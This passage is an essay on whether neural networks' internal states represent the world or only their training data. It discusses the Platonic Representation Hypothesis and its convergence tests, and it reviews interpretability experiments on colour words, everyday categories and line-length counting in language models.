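### What would play each part

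A neural network passes its input through layers of units, and its *weights* determine how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

Networks did not evolve, so their states would have no content under a theory that ties content to evolution. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the problem with Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy has a working brain but no evolutionary history. Shea accepts that its states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as the creature learnt from success and failure. A network's states could acquire content through training in the same way, since training preserves whatever produces successful outputs and changes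 what doesn't.

| What the theory needs | In an animal | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Something that the state varies with | Kinds of berry | Inputs, or the things they describe, which a probe can read off the activations |
| A source of function | Natural selection and learning | Training |
| Relations that mirror other relations | Place cells that fire together for neighbouring places | Distances and directions in activation space |
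| Something that uses the state | The rat's route planning | Later layers, if changing the state changes what they do |

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned several of these requirements into tests, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt. Suppose that a network reads a description of a berry and answers whether the berry is sweet. One of its states represents sweetness if it passes three tests:

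- **Information:** a probe can read sweetness off the state.
- **Use:** removing this information makes the network's answers worse.
- **Misrepresentation:** copying the state from a description of a sweet berry into the network while it reads about a sour one makes it more likely to answer "sweet".

The last test guards against defining the state's content so broadly that the state can't be wrong. But all three tests start from a property the researcher has chosen. In most descriptions, the word "sweet" appears when the berries are sweet, so a state that passes the tests for one will usually pass them for the other. The tests can therefore show that the network has a working representation without showing whether it is about berries or words.

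### The data and the world behind them

Suppose that a network has two internal states and learns to predict whether guidebooks call a berry sweet. The authors copied from one another, and an early one mixed up kinds 2 and 3:

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the berry is sweet | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a guidebook calls it sweet | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

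The best two-state code for predicting the guidebooks groups kind 1 with kind 3 and kind 2 with kind 4. As in the example of the berries with stones, this code keeps 96 per cent of the available information about what the guidebooks say, but only 2 per cent of the information about sweetness. The state for kinds 1 and 3 is right 85 per cent of the time if it means "a guidebook would call this sweet", but only 55 per cent of the time if it means "this is sweet".

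The network's two states match the statistical structure of its training data but not the world that the data describe. If the guidebooks had been correct, the same two states could have matched both, and no test of the network's answers would have shown which one the states represented. To tell them apart, a researcher needs cases where the data and the world differ.

Photographs have a similar limit. An ordinary colour camera records three numbers for each point, so a network that learns from its pictures can't distinguish surfaces that the camera records identically.

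### Whether text alone is enough

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn what words refer to from text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of one of them. The octopus may answer a message about coconuts sensibly, but it can't connect the word to coconuts.

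The argument is most persuasive if content requires a causal link to the thing represented. Structural correspondence seems to offer another route, which Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines. The argument runs as follows:

1. A structural correspondence can give internal states content if the system exploits it.
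2. Correspondences are everywhere, as Newman showed, so finding one isn't enough.
3. To exploit a correspondence, a system must be causally sensitive to the relations between its states, and its success must depend on how closely they match the relations among the things represented.
4. What counts as success depends on the training that gave the system its habits.
5. A match with the real world could help a model succeed even if the model only takes in and produces text.
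6. So a text-only model could represent the real world, and whether any model does is a question for experiments.

Williams assumes the first premise for the sake of argument. The second matters because researchers have found that language models' internal representations of places, dates and colour words are arranged partly like the places, dates and colours themselves. This match could be a coincidence. It could also be a by-product, if people's use of colour words mirrors the relations between colours and the model uses only the match between its representations and how people use the words.

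Williams illustrates causal sensitivity with an example from Shea. If slight differences in hue between brain cells happened to mirror something in the world, the hues would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Language models seem to respond to some relations between their states. Merullo and colleagues found that adding the same list of numbers to a model's activations moved its answer from a country towards that country's capital, for many countries. The change had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams also cautions that each kind of relation needs its own test.

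To show how success depends on the task, Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

Language models first learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. This stage, called *pre-training*, corrects the model when its predictions differ from the text but never for repeating something false, so Williams concludes that the model's task is to produce probable text. Many developers then train their models further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the training. Because raters reject some answers for being false, Williams thinks this stage can make truth part of the task.

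The claim about pre-training seems right, because pre-training rewards a network as much for predicting a false sentence in the text as for predicting a true one, whereas a glass bead never fed the bird's ancestors. But raters also reward false answers that they believe. If they had missed the news about Kraków, they would continue to reward "Warsaw". Williams could reply that raters usually reward true answers because they know the facts, but writers also mostly name Warsaw because it is the capital. Pre-training and training on raters' judgments therefore differ less than Williams suggests. A robot provides a firmer link to the world. Williams mentions one that uses a language model to plan how to clean up a spilled drink, and it succeeds only if it finds a sponge.

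Even a model whose only task is to predict text might use a map of the world as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then adjust its answer. Or it might rely directly on which words tend to occur together. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of states in one layer, either towards the true capitals or towards the cities people most often mention with each country, such as Sydney with Australia and Lagos with Nigeria, and see which adjustment helped the model more. Helping means making the model's text more probable if it has only been pre-trained, and making its answers more accurate if it has been trained with human feedback.

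In a pre-trained model, the layers near the output should match word statistics better than they match a map of the true capitals, almost by definition, because the model is trained to reproduce those statistics. The map could be the better match only in an earlier layer, and only if the model adapts it to many kinds of text. Experimenters would therefore have to search many layers before concluding that a model has no such map.

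Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. When they pushed two models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true location, the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they scored the answers by their truth, although both models had learnt only to predict text, and that they did not test the rival match between activations and word statistics. Text-only models may therefore have content about the world, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

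### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, for example, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it worked so well and relativity were badly wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to networks:

1. Trained networks make very accurate predictions about data they have not met before.
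2. This would be a miracle if their internal states and computations didn't at least roughly match entities and laws in the training data, and so in the natural world.
3. We should prefer an explanation that doesn't involve a miracle.
4. So the states of successful networks correspond to real things, and their computations are a useful guide to real laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the match should become closer as networks predict better.

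The second premise moves directly from the data to the world. The network that learnt from the guidebooks would predict a new guidebook by the same authors very well, and its success would be no miracle, because the new book would repeat the mistake in the earlier ones.

Shortcuts cause a related problem. Suppose that a network learns to recognise sweet berries from photographs in which 95 per cent of the sweet ones are in sunlight and 95 per cent of the sour ones are in shade. If it detects only sunlight, it will classify about 95 per cent of similar new photographs correctly, but it will do no better than chance with berries on a kitchen table. Its success on new data suggests that its state tracks some real regularity in the photographs, in this case sunlight, but doesn't show that it tracks sweetness, as the researchers intended.

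Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". They claim only that some networks have learnt genuine algorithms. Good performance alone can't show which networks these are, so researchers need to test them on data for which these shortcuts fail.

The argument also depends on how common each kind of network is. Suppose that training could produce 10,000 networks, of which 100 match the world and succeed, and that 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495, succeed through shortcuts. Only 100 of the 595 successful networks, about 17 per cent, would then match the world, even though networks that match it are far more likely to succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of Putnam's argument that allows for such base rates, but they don't estimate the rates for networks.

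Even without shortcuts, several internal codes can predict equally well. Let s and l be the shares of light that a surface reflects in the short and long bands. These three networks all answer whether the total exceeds 0.7:

| Network | Internal quantities | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| First | s + l | Compare with 0.7 |
| Second | s and l | Add, then compare with 0.7 |
| Third | s + 2l and l | Subtract the second from the first, then compare with 0.7 |

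The codes give the same answer for every possible surface, so predictive success cannot favour one over another. All the quantities are facts about the surface, so none of the codes is false. But at best the argument shows that a network's internal quantities are objective. It gives no reason to think that they mark divisions a scientist would have independent reason to draw.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument a second time, to defend researchers' accounts of how a particular network works. If an account correctly predicts the activations in every layer and the effects of altering them, it would be a miracle if the account were far from the network's real computation. This argument is better than the first because researchers can look inside the network, so they could easily tell the second network in the table from the third. But researchers can know what a network computes without knowing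 whether the computation is about the world or only about the data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If networks had to match the world to succeed, we would expect successful networks to resemble one another, at least in part. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do. It proposes that networks with different tasks and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and networks recover the reality that casts them.

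Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend toward simple solutions, which should narrow the range of equally predictive codes they learn.

To compare two networks f and g, they looked at which items each network places close together. If S_f(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in the activation space of f, and S_g(i) is the same for g, the *nearest-neighbour overlap* for that item is

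m(i) = |S_f(i) ∩ S_g(i)| / k

The overlap for each item is the number of nearest neighbours that the two networks share, divided by the number taken from each network. For example, if a picture's three nearest neighbours are a, b and c in one network and b, c and d in the other, the overlap is 2/3. The score for the two networks is the average overlap over all items.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 images by measuring how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Models that did well on more of 19 other tasks shared more neighbours with each other. The researchers then gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible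 1, so on average the networks shared fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, such a network ends up with a space in which the similarity of two observations, a and b, equals their *pointwise mutual information*, up to a constant:

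PMI(a, b) = log₂ (P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

This measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs 10 per cent of the time and they occur together 5 per cent of the time, the result is log₂ (0.05 / 0.01) ≈ 2.3 bits. If they occurred together only 1 per cent of the time, the result would be 0.

The argument then assumes that each kind of observation corresponds one to one with events in the world. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, pictures and captions each co-occur in the same pattern as the events, so both kinds of network converge on the same similarities.

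This assumption rules out coarse classes. The two-band sensor gives 0.8 for both A and B, so if A is usually near water and B near rock, the reading 0.8 will be moderately associated with both water and rock. A network that learnt from this sensor would reproduce that blend rather than the two separate patterns. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest that in other cases, the amount of information shared by the two kinds of data limits how similar the networks can become. In support, they found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

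The argument also needs the one-to-one assumption to draw conclusions about the world from the data. The network learns how often observations occur together, which is a fact about its data. Huh and colleagues note that an "event" could be just a label for observations, with no further physical meaning, in which case the networks would converge only on a model of the data.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar representations but objects that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution isn't a representation. The wording of the original hypothesis invites this objection, but pointwise mutual information gives the hypothesis a more definite target, a space in which similarity matches co-occurrence. Whether that space describes reality still depends on how the data relate to the world.

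Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from which colours occur near one another in photographs, and another from language models' internal states for colour words. Both roughly matched the way people arrange colours by similarity. That arrangement describes human perception, so the match doesn't show that networks track how surfaces reflect light.

### Tests of convergence

Whether networks converge depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, near and far, and found only a very weak trend towards convergence. They preferred nearest-neighbour overlap, partly because the exact similarity between very different items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

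Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on measures of representational similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learnt. The CKA score of two unrelated networks rises with the ratio of units to items. Having more layers can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

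To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that each image was paired with a random caption, and calculated the score again. They repeated this many times to find what scores to expect when there is no relationship. They then counted a real score only to the extent that it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. To correct for the number of layers, they repeated the search for the best pair of layers on each shuffled set.

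After the correction, the trend towards convergence in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. Vision and language models still showed agreement on nearest neighbours, but not on the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near which. With n items, unrelated networks of any size share an average fraction k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours by chance. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 0.01, so chance overlap between a single pair of layers wouldn't explain a score of 0.16.

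Two networks can largely agree about which items are neighbours but disagree about how clusters of items are arranged. Suppose that both sort pictures into tight clusters of cats, dogs and cars, and that their clusters have the same members. An item's nearest neighbours will mostly come from the same cluster in both networks, even if one network places cats near dogs and the other places cats near cars. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested for agreement on this larger scale and found it in the relations that link the whole set of items. At both scales, convergence was weaker on measures that required closer agreement about distances. On this evidence, Gröger and colleagues were right that exact distances don't converge, but too quick to limit convergence to neighbourhoods.

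Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, put the measures in a single order to explain why the studies disagree. The convergence that Huh and colleagues claim is at the top, but the overlap they measured is near the bottom. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only for the overlap measure.

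Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that, with 1,024 pairs of images and texts, the overlap captures only coarse structure. With so few items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Adding items brings in closer neighbours, which makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement then collapses unless the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the number of items. They also found that, among recent models, agreement no longer rises with the strength of the language model.

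Two networks could match the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported, 0.16, while agreeing only on coarse groups. Suppose that both sort 1,024 images into the same 16 groups of 64, but that their arrangements within each group are unrelated. An image's ten nearest neighbours in each network are then in effect a random draw from the 63 other images in its group, so the expected overlap is 10/63 ≈ 0.16. With 1,024,000 images in the same 16 groups, the overlap falls to 10/63,999, or about 0.0002, and restoring it to 0.16 would take about 10,000 neighbours per image.

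This doesn't show that real networks agree only about 16 groups, but a score of 0.16 is consistent with that. The tests support a shared coarse structure, but so far they give no good evidence of a single detailed model of reality.

### Agreement and truth

The networks may agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. If two networks learnt from the mistaken guidebooks, both would group kind 1 with kind 3. They would agree perfectly, but their states would be a very poor guide to sweetness.

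Landau and Keren make this objection in general terms, arguing that convergence shows that networks organise information in similar ways but doesn't determine what their states are about. If two networks each give a horse in poor light the same state as a dog, their agreement doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

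They also allow a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. The objection is weaker against this reading, which still needs a way to tell when the shared model is wrong. Landau and Keren suggest studying what a state does in a particular task and which other parts of the network use it, much as Shea's theory requires.

Agreement between networks can be evidence of accuracy once we know what their states are about, although it can't determine what they are about. Suppose that two networks each sort items into two classes and are each wrong about 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, they are both right about 81 per cent of the items and both wrong about 1 per cent. They are therefore wrong in only about 1.2 per cent of the cases where they agree (0.01/0.82). If both copied the same source, they would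 always agree and would still be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Agreement between vision and language models is valuable evidence that they track objective structure, because some of their errors should be independent. For example, a writer might mistakenly call Sydney the capital of Australia, but a photograph of Sydney wouldn't contain that mistake. Other errors may be shared, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, and whoever writes a caption has usually seen the picture.

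Networks also share design features. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. An untrained network has learnt nothing about the world, so this similarity must come from its design and its inputs. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and mainly in the layers that process the input before the model produces an answer. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and shared data statistics. This goes further than the results require, since data statistics often reflect the world. The results do show that networks can be very similar without getting the answer right.

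### What researchers assume

Some researchers write as if networks discover structure and others as if networks construct it. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to classify these assumptions with three questions. Does a paper treat parts of a network, such as units or features, as things in their own right or only as points in a web of relations? If as things in their own right, does it treat structure as discovered or imposed? If discovered, is the structure a pattern in the world or an abstract mathematical object? The answers lead to one of four positions:

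| Position | Main claim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Structural idealism | People impose structures to organise experience and make predictions | 3 |
| Eliminative structuralism | Only structures exist, and things are just points within them | 1 |
| Non-eliminative structuralism | Structures are abstract mathematical objects, and a thing's place in one defines it | 1 |
| Structural realism | Structures exist in nature, and science discovers them | 0 |

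Culcu searched four databases for work published between 2005 and 2025, found 27 suitable papers, and narrowed these to 10 and then to 5. The final choice depended partly on which papers a non-specialist could follow. One person did all the coding.

The sample is too small to show what the field believes, as Culcu acknowledges. It also omits Huh and colleagues, whose hypothesis is close to structural realism. Some of the coding is questionable. Culcu codes Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as treating structure as imposed, but supports this with a passage about why people want explanations of a model's decisions. Someone could accept that passage and still think the model had discovered real structure.

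Structure could be both discovered and imposed, although asking which it is assumes otherwise. As with the eye and its colour classes, a network's design and training could determine which classes it uses, and the members of those classes could still have something real in common.

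## What experiments show about coarse concepts in neural networks

Whether a network's classes match something real is easier to test for one class at a time than for networks in general. A researcher who finds a coarse class in a network can put it through four checks:

- **Target:** does the class carry information about a feature that the researcher has named?
- **Repetition:** does the class still appear when the researcher uses another measuring tool, or trains again from a different random start? If not, it may come from the tool.
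- **Context:** does the class cover the same things in different surroundings?
- **Use:** does altering the state change the network's behaviour in the way that the proposed meaning predicts?

The target and use checks correspond to two of Harding's tests. A class can pass three of the four checks and still be misleading. For example, the network that detected sunlight instead of sweet berries would fail only the context check if tested on its own photographs.

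### Colour words in language models

The longest-running experiments concern colour words. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether models that had only read text arrange these words as people see the colours. They used the CIELAB scale of colour difference, which places each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The comparison had three steps:

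1. Fifty-one speakers of American English had named 330 Munsell chips. For each of 18 common colour words, the researchers averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips that speakers had given that name.
2. They recorded the activations for each word in three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA), averaged over 366 sentences of the form "the skirt is red".
3. They measured how similar each pair of words was in CIELAB and in the model, then checked whether the two sets of similarities came in the same order.

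The score for the last step is *Kendall's τ*, the share of comparisons on which the two orders agree minus the share on which they disagree. For example, they agree if both put red closer to orange than to blue. If τ is 0.24, they agree on 62 per cent of comparisons and disagree on 38 per cent.

BERT's best layer had that score, and ELECTRA's scored 0.23. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the match disappeared. But fastText, a simpler system that represents each word with a single list of numbers, also scored 0.23, and a plain count of which words occur within three words of each other scored 0.17. The highest score, 0.33, came from one layer of RoBERTa when it was given a colour word on its own. In that setting BERT and ELECTRA averaged only 0.01 across their layers, so the match depends heavily on the layer and the sentence.

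Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the models' activations to CIELAB. This looked much more successful, explaining about three quarters more of the variation in the chips' colours than a map fitted to shuffled colours. However, most of that success may come from the speakers' answers. If 40 speakers call a chip green and 11 call it blue, the method places the chip 11/51 of the way from the model's "green" to its "blue". Even if each word had a random list of numbers, a linear map could send every word to its average colour, and the chip would land between green and blue. This would explain why the plain word counts did almost as well as the language models.

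*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models of two to nine billion weights and thousands of descriptions in up to ten languages. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares all pairs of items and gives 1 for a perfect match. The models scored between 0 and 0.2 against CIELAB on most of the data. The score was highest in the early layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last layer. Descriptions of the same colours in different languages matched each other much better, scoring from 0.15 to 0.7, although this match also declined in later layers.

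Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched the CIELAB colour space three to four times better than those without one, such as "dull teal". In Llama 3.1, for example, the best score was 0.36 with a basic colour word and 0.09 without. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learnt the structure of colour language rather than that of colour perception.

Their conclusion seems right, and part of the remaining match may come from something even simpler, the words that descriptions share. In a sample of 122 descriptions, three of the five text-only models scored highest at layer 0, before the network has processed the words. A description's position at that layer is just the average of its words' positions, so "bright red" and "dark red" are close together because they share a word. They also name similar colours, so the positions would match CIELAB to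 some extent even if the model placed "red" no closer to "orange" than to "blue".

The models do hold information about colour. A probe on Mistral's sixth layer distinguished descriptions of warm colours from descriptions of cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers that match CIELAB more closely also do better on such tasks, but the evidence is weak. They calculated 120 correlations, of which 15 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six. They didn't alter any internal states to test whether the models use them.

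### Colour in models that process images

Vision-language models take in both images and text, so their colour states have a more direct source than descriptions. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested whether three such models use the directions that seem to stand for colours. To find the direction for red, they averaged the activations for images of red shapes and subtracted the average for all the images. They then replaced one colour with another:

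h′ = h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b

Here h is the model's state for one part of the image, a is the direction for the colour shown, and b is the direction for the new colour. Suppose a is (1, 0) for red, b is (0, 1) for blue, and h is (3, 1). The state contains 3 units of red, so replacing them with 3 units of blue gives (3, 1) − (3, 0) + (0, 3) = (0, 4).

The directions were found using computer-drawn shapes and tested on 60 photographs. After the change, a model described a red rose as blue. This passes the use check, and the step from drawings to photographs is a good check of context. Directions taken from averages worked consistently better than those from probes, which confirms that a probe can read a feature along a direction the network barely uses. The models also tended to make more errors in tasks with several objects when the directions for two concepts overlapped more.

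The altered states change a colour name, and names come partly from the language side of the model. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) kept the image-processing part of a model the same and varied the size of its language model from 1 to 14 billion weights. It concludes that colour naming depends critically on the language model as well as on what the image-processing part supplies.

To look at the image-processing part alone, Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven vision networks with a model of human colour categories. The model is based on a survey of 2,496 people and has 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red". Colours in the same category also tend to be close in CIELAB, so the researchers had to separate the two kinds of match. They used a partial correlation:

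p = (r_MC − r_MD × r_CD) / √((1 − r_MD²)(1 − r_CD²))

The three correlations compare the network with the categories (MC), the network with CIELAB distance (MD), and the categories with CIELAB distance (CD). If they are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, then p = 0.2/0.52 ≈ 0.38, which is the match that distance doesn't explain. The networks saw each of the 330 Munsell colours as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere:

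| Network and its training | Match to categories, flat patch | Match to categories, sphere | Sphere, beyond CIELAB distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large, fills in hidden parts of images | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base, learns from images without labels | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B, matches images to captions | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP-L, matches images to captions | 0.35 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

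MAE's categories pass the context check, at least for this change of shape and shading, but CLIP's match depends on how the colour appears. In photographs, the networks trained on captions represented the main object's colour better than the background's, by 12 to 14 percentage points. MAE represented both about equally well.

It is less clear that MAE's states match human categories as such. The model of human categories calculates hue, saturation and intensity directly from an image's red, green and blue pixel values, and MAE learns by reconstructing those pixels. Igali and Shamoi controlled for distance in CIELAB but not for distance between pixel values, which may explain some of the remaining match.

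The studies fare differently on the four checks:

| Study | Target | Repetition | Context | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Perceived similarity, weak match | Similar in three models | Much weaker for words on their own | No test |
| Loyola and colleagues | Perceived similarity, weak match | Same decline in several families of model | Partly shared between languages | No test |
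| Igali and Shamoi | Human colour categories, moderate match | MAE leads on both graded measures | Steady in MAE, variable in CLIP | No test |
| Savietto and colleagues | The colour people would name | Works in three models | Carries over from drawings to photographs | Pass |

None of these studies shows that a network tracks reflectance. CIELAB coordinates and pixel values, like cone responses, reduce each spectrum to three numbers that depend on the light. A network that receives only pixels could still track coarse facts about surfaces, as people do, by correcting for the light. To test this, researchers could photograph the same sheets of paper under several coloured lamps and check whether the network's internal state varies with the paper or with the pixel values. The evidence suggests that text-only models capture how people talk about colour, while models that process images capture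 pixel colours and, to some extent, the categories that people name.

### Categories of everyday things

The same problem arises for other categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion weights, with psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

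For each model, the researchers sorted the items' activations into as many clusters as there were human categories, without using the category labels. They then measured the mutual information between clusters and categories, adjusted so that 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the models' input layers and 0.55 for their best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60, and even word lists from the early 2010s did about as well as recent models.

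The models therefore recover a good deal of people's coarse grouping, but matching human categories is different from matching the world. One of the 1970s studies lists the bat as an atypical bird, so a network that puts bats with birds gets credit for agreeing with people, although a zoologist would call it a mistake. For a category such as furniture, how people group things may be the only standard.

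The models matched human judgments less closely on distinctions within a category. Shani and colleagues tested whether models represent some members of a category as more typical than others by measuring how close each item's activations were to those of the category's name. In the input layers, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the models designed to generate text. The correlation was weaker in the layers that separated categories best.

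The researchers conclude that the models capture the borders of categories but miss their internal structure. The result supports the weaker claim that the models don't represent typicality simply as distance from the category's name. They could represent it along some other direction, which a probe trained on people's typicality ratings might find.

Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently models and people compress. For a set of N items divided into classes, they added two costs:

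L = (log₂ N − average of log₂ class size) + β × average squared distance from the class centre

Log₂ class size is averaged over items, so larger classes count for more. For eight items in two classes of four, the first part is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because knowing the class narrows eight possibilities to four. The second part is low when the members of a class are close together in activation space. The total was always lower for the models' clusters than for the human categories. The researchers take this to show that models tend toward efficient compression while people keep richer meanings.

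But the test favours the models, because the sorting method chooses clusters to minimise a distance that the test also uses for scoring. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 9 and 10 along a line in activation space. The method groups {0, 1} and {9, 10}, with an average squared distance of 0.25 from the cluster centres. A person who groups {0, 9} and {1, 10} gets 20.25. Both groupings use 1 bit for the first part of the formula, so the person's grouping scores worse, and human categories in general can hardly score better than the method's. The person may have grouped the items by something that matters, such as which are safe to eat, but the formula doesn't measure that. The measure for colour words, by contrast, scored words on how well they conveyed a named target. Shani and colleagues say they had no such external variable and used closeness within clusters instead.

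Their evidence that the categories are stable is better. The broad match appears in every model they tested and doesn't depend on the wording of the prompts. In OLMo-7B, which they followed through 57 stages of training, the coarse categories formed early, and the match reached 80 per cent of its final level within the first tenth of training. The researchers didn't alter the categories to see whether the models use them.

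### Position in a line of text

The strongest evidence of a coarse but accurate state involves line length in text, a quantity that has nothing to do with human perception. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a language model predicting them has to predict where each line ends. This is hard because the model receives tokens rather than letters, and nothing in its input gives a token's length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted most line breaks correctly.

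The model appears to work in four steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. It estimates the width of the page from earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to estimate how many characters remain.
4. It compares that number with the length of the word it expects next, and breaks the line if the word won't fit.

To see how the model represents the count, the researchers averaged its activations at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them.

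A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while staying compact. A straight line with enough space between counts would have to be very long, and a network can't easily handle very large activations. Giving each count its own dimension would be wasteful.

We can see this with a simplified curve that joins up at the ends. Place the 150 counts around a circle of radius 1, so that each is 2.4° from the next. Neighbours are then about 0.042 apart. Now use four dimensions, and give the count at angle θ the position

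(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

Every point is still at distance 1 from the centre, but neighbours are now about 0.15 apart, 3.6 times as far as before. But some distant counts become similar again. The similarity of two counts separated by an angle d is (cos d + cos 5d)/2, which falls from 1 to −0.10 for counts 15 apart, then rises to 0.65 for counts 30 apart. The real model shows a weaker rebound of the same kind. Gurnee and colleagues call it "ringing" and show that it follows from fitting many positions into few dimensions.

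The model's representation of the character count becomes less precise further along the line. The researchers found ten *features*, candidate concepts that a separate tool learns from the activations, that respond to different ranges of the count. One responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. People's sense of number also becomes less precise as numbers grow, so 4 and 5 are easier to tell apart than 104 and 105. Probes trained on an early layer were typically off by about five characters, but the representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

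The model also overcomes a kind of coarseness that more precision alone would not remove. It estimates the characters remaining in a line using *attention heads*, parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One head gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 do. Other heads respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, so the heads' combined output separates the two cases, as a second sensor would separate surfaces A and B.

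Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve in two ways. First they removed the activations' components in the dimensions that contain it. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. They then changed the count itself. Their test sentence had reached 42 characters in a line of 50, and the next word, "aluminum", wouldn't fit. They subtracted the average activations for 42 characters and added the average for another count:

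new state = old state − average for 42 + average for the chosen count

Altering only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change the predicted line break as it should if the state represented the chosen count. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. A linear probe had already explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the counts, but it would have given the wrong idea of the curve's shape.

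The count also passes the repetition check, at least within this one model. Probes, averages and learned features all revealed the same curve. Learned feature lists of three different sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges. The researchers did not compare separately trained copies of the model.

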